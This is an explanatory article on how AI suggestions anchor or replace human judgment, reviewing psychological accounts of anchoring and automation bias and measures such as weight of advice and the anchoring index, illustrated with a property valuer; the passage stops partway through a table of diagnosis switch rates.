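# Anchoring on AI suggestions: how an AI's answer shifts or replaces a person's own judgment

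## What it means to anchor on an AI suggestion

A person anchors on an AI suggestion when their judgment moves towards an answer that an AI system displayed before they had settled on one. For example, a property valuer working alone would have put a house at 300,000, but the valuation software displays 360,000 and the valuer writes 330,000. The displayed figure raised the valuation by 30,000, though the valuer may sincerely regard 330,000 as an independent professional opinion.

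Psychologists have studied such pulls on judgment since the 1970s, at first using numbers that had nothing to do with AI or advice. Another line of research, on cockpits and control rooms, examined people who let an automated aid do their checking for them. Both now apply to the many jobs in which software gives an answer to someone who has to exercise judgment.

An anchor is a value or answer that a person sees before making a judgment. The judgment then moves towards it. The valuer's anchor was 360,000. The valuer made a partial adjustment by ending between the two figures; entering 360,000 would have been full adoption.

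When an answer is a label, such as a diagnosis, a person often can't move partway towards the AI's suggestion, although their confidence can shift by degrees. For example, a clinician correctly decides that an X-ray shows no pneumonia, then changes the diagnosis after the software marks the image as pneumonia. Changing a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice is a harmful switch, which medical papers call a negative consultation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also uses "negative consultation" for numerical estimates, in this case pathology experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in an image. This use requires someone to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct.

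### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), involved no advice. Participants watched a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100. The wheel looked random, but the experimenters had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, blog post). Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

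Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number in front of them, the anchor, and adjust towards their own final answer. Adjustment is insufficient when it stops too early. People who began at 10 worked upwards and stopped around 25, while those who began at 65 worked downwards and stopped around 45. The anchor's influence is visible even without knowing the true percentage, because both groups faced the same question and had, on average, the same knowledge of it. The 20-point gap between them therefore has to come from the wheel, and at least one group must have stopped short.

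Starting from a nearby value can still be reasonable. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes such shortcuts as economical and usually effective, though they lead to predictable errors. Collins gives the example of a buyer who bases an offer for a four-bedroom house on the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. This is reasonable if the buyer then adjusts properly for the extra bedroom and any other differences, but the buyer may stop adjusting too soon. The participants at the wheel had a worse problem because their starting point had no bearing on the question.

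### Why an AI estimate differs from the wheel

The number on the wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had on an answer was a mistake. Few numbers that people meet outside a laboratory are so uninformative. Collins points out that even someone asked "Was Elvis older or younger than 75 when he died?" might suppose that the speaker picked 75 for a reason.

If AI valuation software has learned from thousands of sales, its figure is evidence about a house's price, and a valuer who ignores it discards that evidence. Suppose a valuer estimates 300,000 and raises the estimate to 330,000 after seeing the software's figure. If the house sells for 340,000, the revision has cut the error from 40,000 to 10,000, but if it sells for 290,000, the same revision has raised the error from 10,000 to 40,000. One sale therefore cannot show whether revising was sensible. Judging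 that requires a record of how accurate the valuer and the software have each been over many houses.

Moving somewhat toward a suggestion can generally be expected to help. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) explains that taking a human adviser's independent, well-meant opinion increases accuracy, because combining independent opinions reduces their errors. Suppose the valuer and the software each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 30,000, neither tends to value too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The midpoint of their figures then has a typical error of 30,000 divided by the square root of 2, or about 21,000. But if the software's typical error is 60,000, the midpoint's is about 33,500, and the valuer would do better alone. The benefit also shrinks when the two make similar errors. If both rely on the same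 few neighbouring sales and miss the damp in the cellar, averaging their figures helps little.

Much of the literature nevertheless defines anchoring as an error. Rosbach and colleagues describe it as giving disproportionate weight to the first piece of information, which presupposes that somebody knows the proportionate weight. Everybody knows that the wheel's number deserves no weight, but the right weight for an AI system's answer depends on how good the system is and what the person had reason to believe about it. Collins therefore objects to the phrase "anchoring bias" for people who follow AI advice. Someone who was given good reason to think a system reliable and then followed it into a mistake used the information reasonably, even though the decision came out worse.

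The objection is a good reason to avoid the word "bias" and to use "anchor" as a neutral term for anything that pulls a judgment toward it. But informative advice can also affect people in ways unrelated to the information it carries, as the number on the wheel does. If the same estimate from the same system moves people further when it appears at the start of the task than at the end, the extra movement cannot come from what the estimate reveals about the house, which is the same in both cases.

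### Automation bias and commission errors

Research on automation approached the question through accidents. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with automated decision aids, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The clinician who accepted the false pneumonia label made a commission error. If the software had left a real pneumonia unmarked and the clinician had missed it for that reason, that would have been an omission error. In that case, no displayed answer would have shifted the clinician's judgment, unless the clinician took the missing mark to mean that the lungs were clear.

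A harmful switch is a commission error with a correct first answer on record. Many commission errors lack that record. If a clinician sees the AI's label from the start and approves it when it is wrong, nobody can tell whether the clinician would have been right without it.

Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. This definition goes back to Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a looser definition that is common in policy writing, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A valuer who inspects the house, compares recent sales and then gives the software's figure too much weight shows automation bias only under the looser definition. The older definition is more useful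 to a manager because it describes a habit the manager could check for, namely whether people still open the file.

That habit can stay hidden for a long time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, tie both kinds of error to imperfect aids. While the aid is right, a person who has stopped checking gives the same answers as one who checks everything, so a long run of good results is no evidence that anyone is still checking.

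### AI-first work, person-first work and the judge-advisor experiment

In AI-first work, the software shows its answer before the person has recorded one, while in person-first work it shows its answer afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both with radiologists reading X-rays. One group saw each image together with the AI's output, which consisted of a yes-or-no estimate and a confidence value. The other group made a provisional diagnosis and then clicked a button to reveal the same output. Showing the image and the output together counts as AI-first because the radiologist has not yet recorded a diagnosis. The AI-generated summary at the top of a page of search results is also AI-first, and is probably the example most people know best. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) treats that position as a possible cause of anchoring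 and tests it against summaries placed in the middle of the page.

When a person sees the AI's answer before forming their own, nobody can later tell from the record whether it influenced them. In the valuer's case, nobody would see the unaided estimate of 300,000. The file would contain only an AI estimate of 360,000 and a signed valuation of 330,000, and it would look the same if the valuer had arrived at 330,000 unaided. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment with an image task, collects a first choice before showing the recommendation because an observer otherwise cannot tell whether a matching choice reflects influence or agreement. It also does so to let workers know that someone is reliably tracking how often they adopt the AI's recommendation. In an ordinary office, that knowledge might well change how people behave, so collecting a first answer may affect the behaviour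 it is meant to measure.

Psychologists had a procedure of this kind long before current AI tools. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is whoever has to give the answer. Schultze and colleagues describe the steps: the judge makes a first estimate, receives the adviser's recommendation and then makes a final estimate, which may repeat the first one, copy the advice or combine the two. The valuer's three figures match these steps. The advice's influence is usually measured as the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers, which here is one half.

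The judge remains responsible for the result, as Treffenstädt (2017) notes in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*. He adds that the adviser in many of these experiments is only a series of computer-generated numbers or estimates from earlier participants. That was a weakness for Treffenstädt, who wanted to study how advisers react when a judge disregards them. It is convenient for studying AI advice, because an AI's estimates can replace those numbers without changing the procedure.

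The first estimate in such an experiment is still not quite what the person would have said had they expected no advice. People who expect help may make a rougher guess to begin with, and people who have committed to a number may want to defend it. One older explanation is that judges anchor on their own first estimate and move too little from it towards the advice, though Treffenstädt considers the rival explanations better supported. The wheel experiment avoided these difficulties by giving different groups different numbers and comparing their answers. Researchers can do the same in AI-first work by giving some valuers a high AI figure and others a low one, but this shows the effect on the group, not on any single valuer.

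### The questions for someone in charge of AI-assisted work

Suppose the valuer's employer notices that signed valuations are close to the software's figures. This alone is little evidence of anchoring, since good valuers and good software should often agree. The employer would also want to know how the software's figure affects the valuers' thinking. They may adjust too little from it, recall mostly the evidence that fits it, or answer the easier question of what figure the software gave. The next question is how far the figure moves their valuations, which requires a formula and a suitable comparison to measure. Whether that movement is a mistake depends on how accurate the valuers and the software are.

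The answers to the next questions depend on the kind of work. How far do AI suggestions move prices, forecasts and drug doses? Does a court respond in the same way when it sees a risk score before deciding on bail or a sentence? When people go wrong after wrong advice, have they moved part of the way toward the AI's answer or adopted it entirely? How do suggestions that agree with a person affect them, compared with suggestions that contradict them? Writing, opinions and ideas need separate treatment, because a paragraph from a language model can shape what someone writes without providing a number to measure the change against.

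The remaining questions are about how to arrange the job. Someone has to decide whether the person or the AI answers first, and whether the screen shows a single recommendation, several possible answers or only the evidence. The employer would need to know whether more time, rewards for accuracy, warnings and prompts to argue the other side work well enough to justify the time and money they take. The employer would also need to know whether the evidence for any of these changes is firm enough to make them now.

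## Deciding which mental process is at work

A valuer who would have said 300,000 might sign for 330,000 or even 360,000 after seeing the software's estimate of 360,000. We can't tell from these figures alone which mental process caused the change. The valuer may have started from the software's figure and come down only until the number seemed acceptable. Or the valuer may have asked whether the house could be worth 360,000, and remembered the new kitchen but forgotten the main road. A third possibility is that the valuer stopped thinking about the house and reported the software's figure. The difference matters to an employer because a valuer who stops adjusting too soon needs different help from one who copies the software.

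### Starting at the AI's figure and stopping too soon

Later psychologists described Tversky and Kahneman's process of adjustment as a loop. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The person first checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it is, the anchor becomes the answer. If it isn't, the person moves some distance away and checks again, and keeps going until a value seems plausible.

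Suppose the valuer would defend any figure between 270,000 and 330,000, and the software suggests 360,000. The valuer works down from there, rejects 345,000, and signs at 330,000 because it looks defensible, although 300,000, in the middle of the range, was the better guess. Epley and Gilovich gave this explanation in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006): people stop at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to search for a more accurate one. A valuer who doesn't know the district will find a wider range of figures plausible, and so will stop sooner. Some theorists defend stopping early as a sensible way to save time.

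If the software had displayed 325,000, the figure would have passed the first check and the valuer would have signed for exactly that amount. An employer who finds the software's figures copied exactly can't rule out adjustment, because the loop produces exact copies whenever the AI's answer is already believable. For a good system, that is most of the time.

### Testing whether the AI could be right

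*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposed a different account, selective accessibility, which the two researchers developed further in 1999. They doubted adjustment partly because anchors work even when they are plausible from the start. One of their examples was Northcraft and Neale's house-price experiment, which used anchors from $65,900 to $83,900 for a house listed at $74,900. All of those prices were acceptable, so people had no idea how far to adjust from them.

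According to the selective accessibility account, a person who sees a value tests whether it could be correct by looking for things that would be true if it were. The valuer wonders whether the house could be worth 360,000 and thinks of the new kitchen, the large garden and a neighbour's sale at 355,000. The valuer thinks of the main road and the damp cellar late or not at all. When the valuer settles on a figure, the facts freshest in mind all favour a high one, so 330,000 seems to follow from the evidence. Even a valuer who rejected 360,000 outright may end up too close to it.

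To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students in a university cafeteria about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some students, for example, said whether the Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. The instructions described the numbers as randomly chosen. The students then estimated either the same dimension or a different one, such as the Gate's width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, they differed by only 0.24. If the number 150 had simply stuck in people's heads, it should have influenced the width estimates as much as the height estimates, so the experimenters concluded that information about the building's height caused the effect. The evidence for that conclusion is limited,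 because each of the four groups had only about eight students. If the conclusion also applied to the valuer, the software's price would influence the valuer's price but have little effect on an estimate of the floor area.

Implausible anchors should work differently. A valuer can reject a figure of three million for a terraced house from general knowledge of terraced houses, without thinking about the particular house. In another of Strack and Mussweiler's studies, people took longer to give their own estimate after an implausible anchor than after a plausible one, which is what we would expect if rejecting the implausible anchor had brought no useful facts to mind.

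### Answering "what does the AI say?"

Kahneman and Shane Frederick introduced attribute substitution in a 2002 paper. Kahneman (2018) defines it in the text of his Nobel lecture: a person who has to assess one attribute of something instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone who has to estimate how many long-distance couples split up in their first year may, in effect, report how easily they can think of couples who did.

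A valuer who has to decide what a house is worth may instead answer the easier, closely related question of what the software estimated. That answer is already on the screen. A valuer who makes this switch writes down the software's figure of 360,000 without adjusting it. In the same way, a clinician who has to decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia may report the software's label instead.

Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as a heuristic replacement for one's own checking. This fits well with Kahneman and Frederick's definition, although theirs concerns which question a person answers rather than what work the person skips. In practice the two will often occur together, because someone who has changed the question has no reason to do the checking that the original question required.

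Kahneman adds that people who substitute usually don't notice that they are answering a different question. When they do notice, they modify the answer or abandon it. This excludes a valuer who decides, after years of comparing results, that the software is the better judge and copies its figure on purpose. That valuer is deferring deliberately, which may be reasonable, but the written valuation looks the same as it would under substitution.

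Kahneman states that the newer definition of heuristics, as attribute substitution, excludes anchoring. People sometimes confuse the two, understandably, since Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article listed anchoring among its three heuristics. In substitution, a person judges a different attribute from the one in question, such as similarity instead of probability. In anchoring, the person still judges the right attribute, but one value of it has temporarily become easier to think of. The valuer who drifts to 330,000 is still valuing the house, unlike the one who reports the software's figure.

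The distinction between the two processes matters when the anchor is an AI's answer, because the same answer can set off either one. An estimate of 360,000 can act as a value of the attribute being judged, the house's price, and also as the answer to an easier question. If an employer calls both processes anchoring, it can't distinguish a valuer who inspected the house but gave the software too much weight from one who did not inspect it.

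Kahneman also describes a strict test for substitution. Researchers wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another group ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.97. The researchers had made Tom resemble students in the less popular fields and had told the second group that the sketch was unreliable, so sound rankings of likelihood would have put the more popular fields first, reversing the order of the resemblance rankings.

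A test with AI advice needs a similar method, because a valuer's agreement with the software is informative only for houses where the software's figure is wrong and the valuer had enough information to tell.

### What each account predicts for AI advice

The accounts lead to different expectations about what an employer would find in the files.

| | Anchoring and adjustment | Selective accessibility | Attribute substitution |
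|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of final answers | Each person stops at the near edge of their own plausible range; exact copies if the AI's figure is already plausible | The whole spread shifts towards the AI's figure, with no pile-up on it | A pile-up exactly on the AI's figure, with everyone else near their unaided answer |
| More time and effort | Answers move away from the AI's figure, at least when people know which way to go | No clear prediction | Helps if the person notices the switch |
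| Evidence people cite | Why the AI's figure is too high or too low | Mostly facts that fit the AI's figure | The AI's answer, or reasons found afterwards |
| An implausible suggestion | People stop at the near edge of their range, however wild the suggestion | Few relevant facts come to mind; people may fall back on adjustment | The person is likely to notice and return to the real question |

The entries on cited evidence and the pile-up under substitution are largely inferences from the definitions rather than predictions by the people who proposed the accounts. Strack and Mussweiler suggested that people faced with an implausible anchor may adjust to the edge of their range, so the last row can't separate their account from adjustment. The top row is hard to interpret because an office may contain some people who adopt the AI's answer and others who adjust from it.

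The evidence that people cite needs careful interpretation, although it is the most convenient kind for an employer to use because it is already in the files. A valuer who copied the AI's figure and then had to fill in a box marked "reasons" would probably list the kitchen and the garden, just as a valuer whose memory had been selective would. Notes made before the valuer settled on a figure would be more informative than notes written to justify it.

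### Whether people adjust from a figure someone gave them

*Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2001) found that people adjusted from an anchor only when they had produced it themselves. For example, someone asked what year George Washington became president may start from 1776, knowing that the answer must be later, and work forward. People who described their thinking aloud mentioned adjusting from such self-generated anchors but not from numbers the experimenter had provided. In two further studies, people induced to nod their heads, as if accepting each value, stayed closer to the anchor than people who shook their heads, but again only when the anchor was self-generated. An AI's suggestion is a provided anchor, so on this evidence adjustment would be the wrong explanation for its effect.

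Research on rewards seemed to confirm the division. Paying people for accuracy moved their answers further from anchors they had chosen themselves, but hardly affected their answers when an experimenter provided the anchor. Many psychologists concluded that nobody adjusts from a provided anchor. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) proposed another explanation in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. People choose their own anchor because they know which side of it the answer lies on, but they are often unsure of this when the anchor is provided. If they are unsure and try harder, they may decide that their first adjustment went too far and move back towards the anchor.

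They tested this with two questions that people could answer by starting from normal human body temperature. One group estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, which they knew had to be above normal. The other estimated the average body temperature of a bobcat, without knowing whether it was higher or lower. Participants could then revise their first answer for a chance to win a $100 gift card. Among the 225 people who had used normal human temperature as their anchor, those estimating the human record moved 0.24 standard deviations further from it, while those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved 0.21 back towards it. In their other studies, rewards also moved people further from anchors they were given, as long as they knew which direction to adjust.

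If Simmons and colleagues are right, the effect of thinking harder depends on what a valuer knows about the software. A valuer who has just been in a damp cellar, and knows the software has no data on damp cellars, knows that the price should come down, and more thought should lead them to lower it further. A valuer who doesn't know this may think harder and end up closer to 360,000.

Time pressure offers another test, because if anchoring happens when people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should make it stronger. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people in total, and fixed their analysis plans in advance. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either twice or half the true length. A two-minute limit on the whole list cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. But the gap between estimates after high and low hints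 was 1,629 kilometres with the limit and 1,507 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In another study, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions with or without a seven-second limit, and the limit again had no detectable effect on anchoring.

The remaining two studies are weaker evidence than the total of 898 suggests. In them, people marked a point on a scale or chose between two answers, and the usual pull towards the anchor disappeared, leaving nothing for time pressure to strengthen. On the scale, high anchors even led to lower estimates. The time limits may also have made people adjust faster instead of stopping earlier, as Röseler and colleagues acknowledge for the river study. They reject the model in which people move steadily away from the anchor in one direction, and conclude that people probably move back and forth. They still consider adjustment the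 most promising idea in the field, but think it needs to be revised first.

The 2006 finding that able and willing people adjust further is also in some doubt. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts lists one failed replication of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* and one with mixed results. The failed replication found evidence that warning people about anchoring does not change how far they adjust from their own anchors.

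### Whether an anchor brings fitting evidence to mind

Selective accessibility was the standard explanation for the effect of provided anchors when Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. They ran four experiments using a test from the earlier literature that they regarded as a signature of the process, and a fifth using another method. None produced the evidence they were looking for. They were trying to repeat a study called *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, and FORRT's entry for that study records the outcome as failed.

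Röseler and colleagues call selective accessibility falsified. That is stronger than the results warrant, because Harris and colleagues also concluded that some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis and advised against using them for this purpose. If a test doesn't follow properly from a theory, its results are limited evidence about that theory, and this applies to the earlier successes as well as the failures.

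Štěpán Bahník's work offers evidence both for and against selective accessibility. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) reasoned that an anchor should lose its effect if the final question already brings the same facts to mind. They reported that overlap did weaken the effect, as selective accessibility predicts. In a later preprint, *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník asked people to compare something with an anchor and then name an example from the same category. If a high price for a car brought expensive cars to mind, for instance, people should have named more of them. Bahník reported that the anchors had no such effect.

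All this concerns what people recall. But if software displays comparable sales that support its estimate, a valuer could reason from a one-sided set of facts even if anchors don't affect memory.

Simmons and colleagues argue that the two accounts are compatible, because both processes can affect the same answer. Evidence for one process is therefore not evidence against the other. Suppose the highest figure the valuer would normally defend is 320,000. Adjusting down from the software's 360,000 and stopping early, the valuer would end at 320,000. But if thinking about the software's figure has also brought the kitchen and the garden to mind, 330,000 seems defensible, and the valuer stops there. Stopping early then accounts for 20,000 of the 30,000 rise in the valuation, and selective recall accounts for the other 10,000.

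### When the anchor changes what the numbers mean

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor can change how a person uses the response scale without changing their opinion of the object. Under this scale distortion theory, the valuer thinks the house is fairly expensive for the street both before and after seeing the software's figure of 360,000. But that figure makes a price of 300,000 seem lower than it did before, so the valuer expresses "fairly expensive" as 330,000. Under selective accessibility, the anchor changes what the valuer believes about the house.

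Scale distortion theory implies that an anchor in one unit shouldn't affect an answer in another, and Frederick and Mochon found no anchoring across scales. It also implies that other judgments on the same scale should dilute the effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this by inserting several comparisons on the same scale between the anchor and the final estimate. According to the theory, these should have removed the original anchor's distortion, but the anchoring effect survived, so scale distortion can't be the only cause. In AI-assisted work, the software's figure usually stays on the screen until the person answers, so there is no gap between anchor and answer in which the two theories would predict different results.

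A simpler cause may be that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme, as *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger one. A form that asks valuers whether their figure is within 5 percent of the software's could have a similar effect, because a 10 percent difference might then feel extreme.

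### What experiments with AI advice have tested

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the physicians read that it came from an AI system and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate in both groups, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy.

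Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have anchored the physicians to a diagnosis and led them to look for features consistent with it. This explanation describes selective accessibility, though they don't use the term. They measured diagnoses, ratings of the advice and confidence, which don't show what features the physicians looked for. Wrong answers after wrong advice don't distinguish between the three accounts, because all three predict them. The physicians also had the advice from the start, so nobody knows what each of them would have diagnosed without it.

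Two details provide weak clues. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not affect their diagnostic accuracy. If they had been deliberately deferring to a source they trusted, their lower opinion of the AI should have made them somewhat less likely to follow its wrong advice, though Gaube and colleagues note that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter. Physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. If they had answered the easier question without noticing, they might not have felt this doubt, but difficult X-rays could also explain the pattern by lowering both accuracy and confidence.

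Röseler and colleagues came closest to studying advice in their experiment with the seven-second limit, which presented each anchor as another participant's answer. They point out that people tend to discount what others tell them and may do so just as much when hurried, which could explain why the limit had no effect. People may not discount an AI's answer in the same way, so the result can't simply be applied to AI suggestions.

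For now, the predictions about time, cited evidence and implausible suggestions rest on experiments with general-knowledge questions or on reasoning from definitions, so an employer should treat them as hypotheses about AI advice. To test the prediction about evidence, researchers could show different groups of clinicians a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none, then ask them to list what they see in an X-ray before diagnosing it. If selective accessibility explains the clinicians' errors, the wrong suggestion should change the list as well as the diagnosis. If a clinician merely reported the software's label, the list could be accurate and still contradict the diagnosis.

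## Measuring how far a suggestion moves a judgment

An employer can measure how far the software's figure moves a valuation without knowing the mental process behind the change. The method depends on whether the office records first estimates or only final ones, and on whether the answers are numbers or labels.

### Weight of advice

The usual measure in judge-advisor experiments, the share of the gap that the final estimate covers, is called weight of advice. Harvey and Fischer introduced it in 1997. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then:

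weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

For the valuer who started at 300,000, saw 360,000 and signed for 330,000, the score is 30,000 / 60,000, or 0.5. Someone who keeps the first estimate scores 0, and someone who adopts the advice scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative score, and going past it gives a score above 1.

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used the judge-advisor procedure with 157 British general practitioners (GPs). The GPs read 20 patient descriptions and estimated each patient's chance of having colorectal cancer, before and after seeing the figure from QCancer, a risk calculator. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so that nobody would leave an answer unchanged out of laziness.

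The average weight was 0.54, or about halfway to the algorithm's figure, but only 12 percent of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs kept their first estimate in 29 percent of responses and adopted the algorithm's figure exactly in 27 percent. An average can hide this kind of split. If ten valuers first estimate 300,000 and an AI suggests 360,000, their average final estimate is 330,000 whether all ten move to 330,000 or five stay at 300,000 and five copy the AI. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, therefore treats these strategies separately. A simpler option for an employer is to report the shares of people who didn't move, who copied the AI and who ended in between.

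The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Pálfi and colleagues had to leave out 215 of their 3,140 responses for this reason. A first estimate close to the advice can also produce an extreme value. Suppose a valuer starts at 359,000, sees advice of 360,000, then remembers the damp cellar and settles on 355,000. The weight of advice is −4,000 / 1,000, or −4. In an average, this one case would cancel out eight valuers who each moved halfway to the advice.

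Researchers usually trim values outside the range from 0 to 1, replacing those below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. Pálfi and colleagues trimmed 106 responses. Only nine responses had moved away from the algorithm's suggestion, so nearly all the trimmed ones must have gone past it. After trimming, these looked like exact copies of the suggestion. Trimming affected few responses here, but in an office where people often overreact to the software, it would hide the overreaction.

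*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people use advice, in a sense, even when they give it a weight of 0. For example, a valuer who stays at 300,000 after seeing a suggestion of 305,000 may feel surer of their estimate.

### A version that stays between 0 and 1

Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised weight of advice, which avoids trimming:

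normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, whatever its direction. The valuer again scores 30,000 / (30,000 + 30,000), or 0.5.

However, the measure no longer distinguishes moving towards the AI's figure from moving away from it. A valuer who goes from 300,000 to 315,000 after seeing the AI's figure of 360,000 scores 15,000 / 60,000, or 0.25. Another who distrusts the software and drops from 300,000 to 270,000 scores 30,000 / 120,000, which is also 0.25. If the first estimate already equals the AI's figure, any change scores exactly 0.5, although the valuer can only have moved away. The formula is undefined only when the first estimate, the final estimate and the AI's figure are all the same.

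### Comparing people who saw different figures

In AI-first work, the valuer makes no estimate before seeing the software's figure, so neither formula has a value for I. If the valuer reconstructs an estimate afterwards, it may already have moved towards that figure. The employer can still randomly assign valuers to see different figures and compare the groups, as in the wheel experiment.

The anchoring index turns that comparison into a single number. It comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, published in 1995. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities without any anchors. The experimenters then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants, who said whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor before giving their own estimate. One question, which *What have I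 just done?* recounts, asked whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 70 miles, or than 2,000 miles. The formula is:

anchoring index = (median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose ten valuers see a software figure of 360,000 for the house and ten others see 240,000. The first group's median valuation is 330,000 and the second's is 280,000. The medians differ by 50,000 and the software figures by 120,000, so the index is 50,000 / 120,000, or about 0.42. The index was similar in the wheel of fortune experiment, where anchors of 65 and 10 led to median estimates of 45 and 25, giving 20 / 55, or 0.36.

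A calibration group also shows whether high and low figures shift judgments equally. If ten more valuers see no figure and their median is 300,000, the high figure moved valuations by 30,000 of a possible 60,000, or 0.5, and the low figure by 20,000 of a possible 60,000, or 0.33. Jacowitz and Kahneman also used the calibration group to convert answers into percentiles, which let them pool questions about different quantities.

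Assigning the displayed figures at random makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice without a first estimate. The weight-of-advice formula can be rearranged as F = (1 − w)I + wA, where w is the weight. Because assignment is random, the two groups would have given the same answers on average without the software, apart from chance. Subtracting one group's average final estimate from the other's therefore removes the I term and leaves w multiplied by the gap between the two displayed figures. Dividing by that gap gives w, provided that w is about the same for high and low figures. An employer can't get the same result by comparing houses for which the software gave high and low figures, because valuers working alone would also have valued those houses differently.

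The index can be unstable when people split into two groups. If half the valuers ignore the software and half copy it, one more valuer copying it can shift the median from one group's estimates to the other's. The mean is more stable in that case, though it still hides the split.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each participant was then randomly shown either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. Seeing the aggressive recommendation rather than the conservative one moved final portfolios 0.37 up the scale, or 37 percent of the distance between the two recommendations.

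They also calculated each person's weight of advice, using a version of the formula that handles several quantities at once. It averaged 0.51 among the 323 people who revised, and 0.41 across everyone when the 77 who didn't revise were counted as zeros. The 0.41 differs from the group comparison's 0.37 because weight of advice divides each person's movement by the distance from their own starting portfolio to the advice, while the group comparison uses the same distance for everyone.

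The average distance to the recommendation people saw fell by 0.11, and the distance to the one they hadn't seen fell by 0.03. Some of the second drop was to be expected, since both recommendations lay in roughly the same direction from most starting portfolios. If the two distances had fallen equally, there would have been little reason to attribute the change to the particular advice people received.

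### Regression with many judgments

When an office has a first estimate, an AI figure and a final estimate for many houses, it can fit a regression:

F = b₀ + b₁I + b₂A + error

Here b₂ estimates how much higher the final valuation is, on average, when the AI's figure is one unit higher and the first estimate is the same. The equation doesn't divide by A − I, so cases in which the valuer and the AI agreed can stay in the analysis.

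*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends a mixed-effects version, which allows people and cases to differ. An ordinary regression treats 20 valuations by the same cautious valuer as if they came from 20 people. The mixed-effects version can also estimate separate weights for different people or sources. Rebholz (2023) used it to show that experts gave advice less weight than laypeople did.

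Regression can't easily separate the effects of I and A when the valuer and the software draw on the same information. If both rely on the same neighbouring sales, I and A rise and fall together, and few cases show which one the final estimate followed. Dropping I from the equation doesn't help unless the AI's figures vary at random. Otherwise, expensive houses get high figures from both the software and the valuers, so the regression shows a strong link between A and the final estimate even if the valuers never see the software's figures.

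### Counting changed labels

For diagnoses and other categorical judgments, the useful measure is the switch rate, split by whether the person's first answer and the AI's answer were right. For example, a clinician might judge whether each of 200 X-rays shows pneumonia, first alone and then with the AI's label.

| First answer | AI's label | X-rays | Changed answers | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
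| Right | Right | 140 | 2 | 1% |
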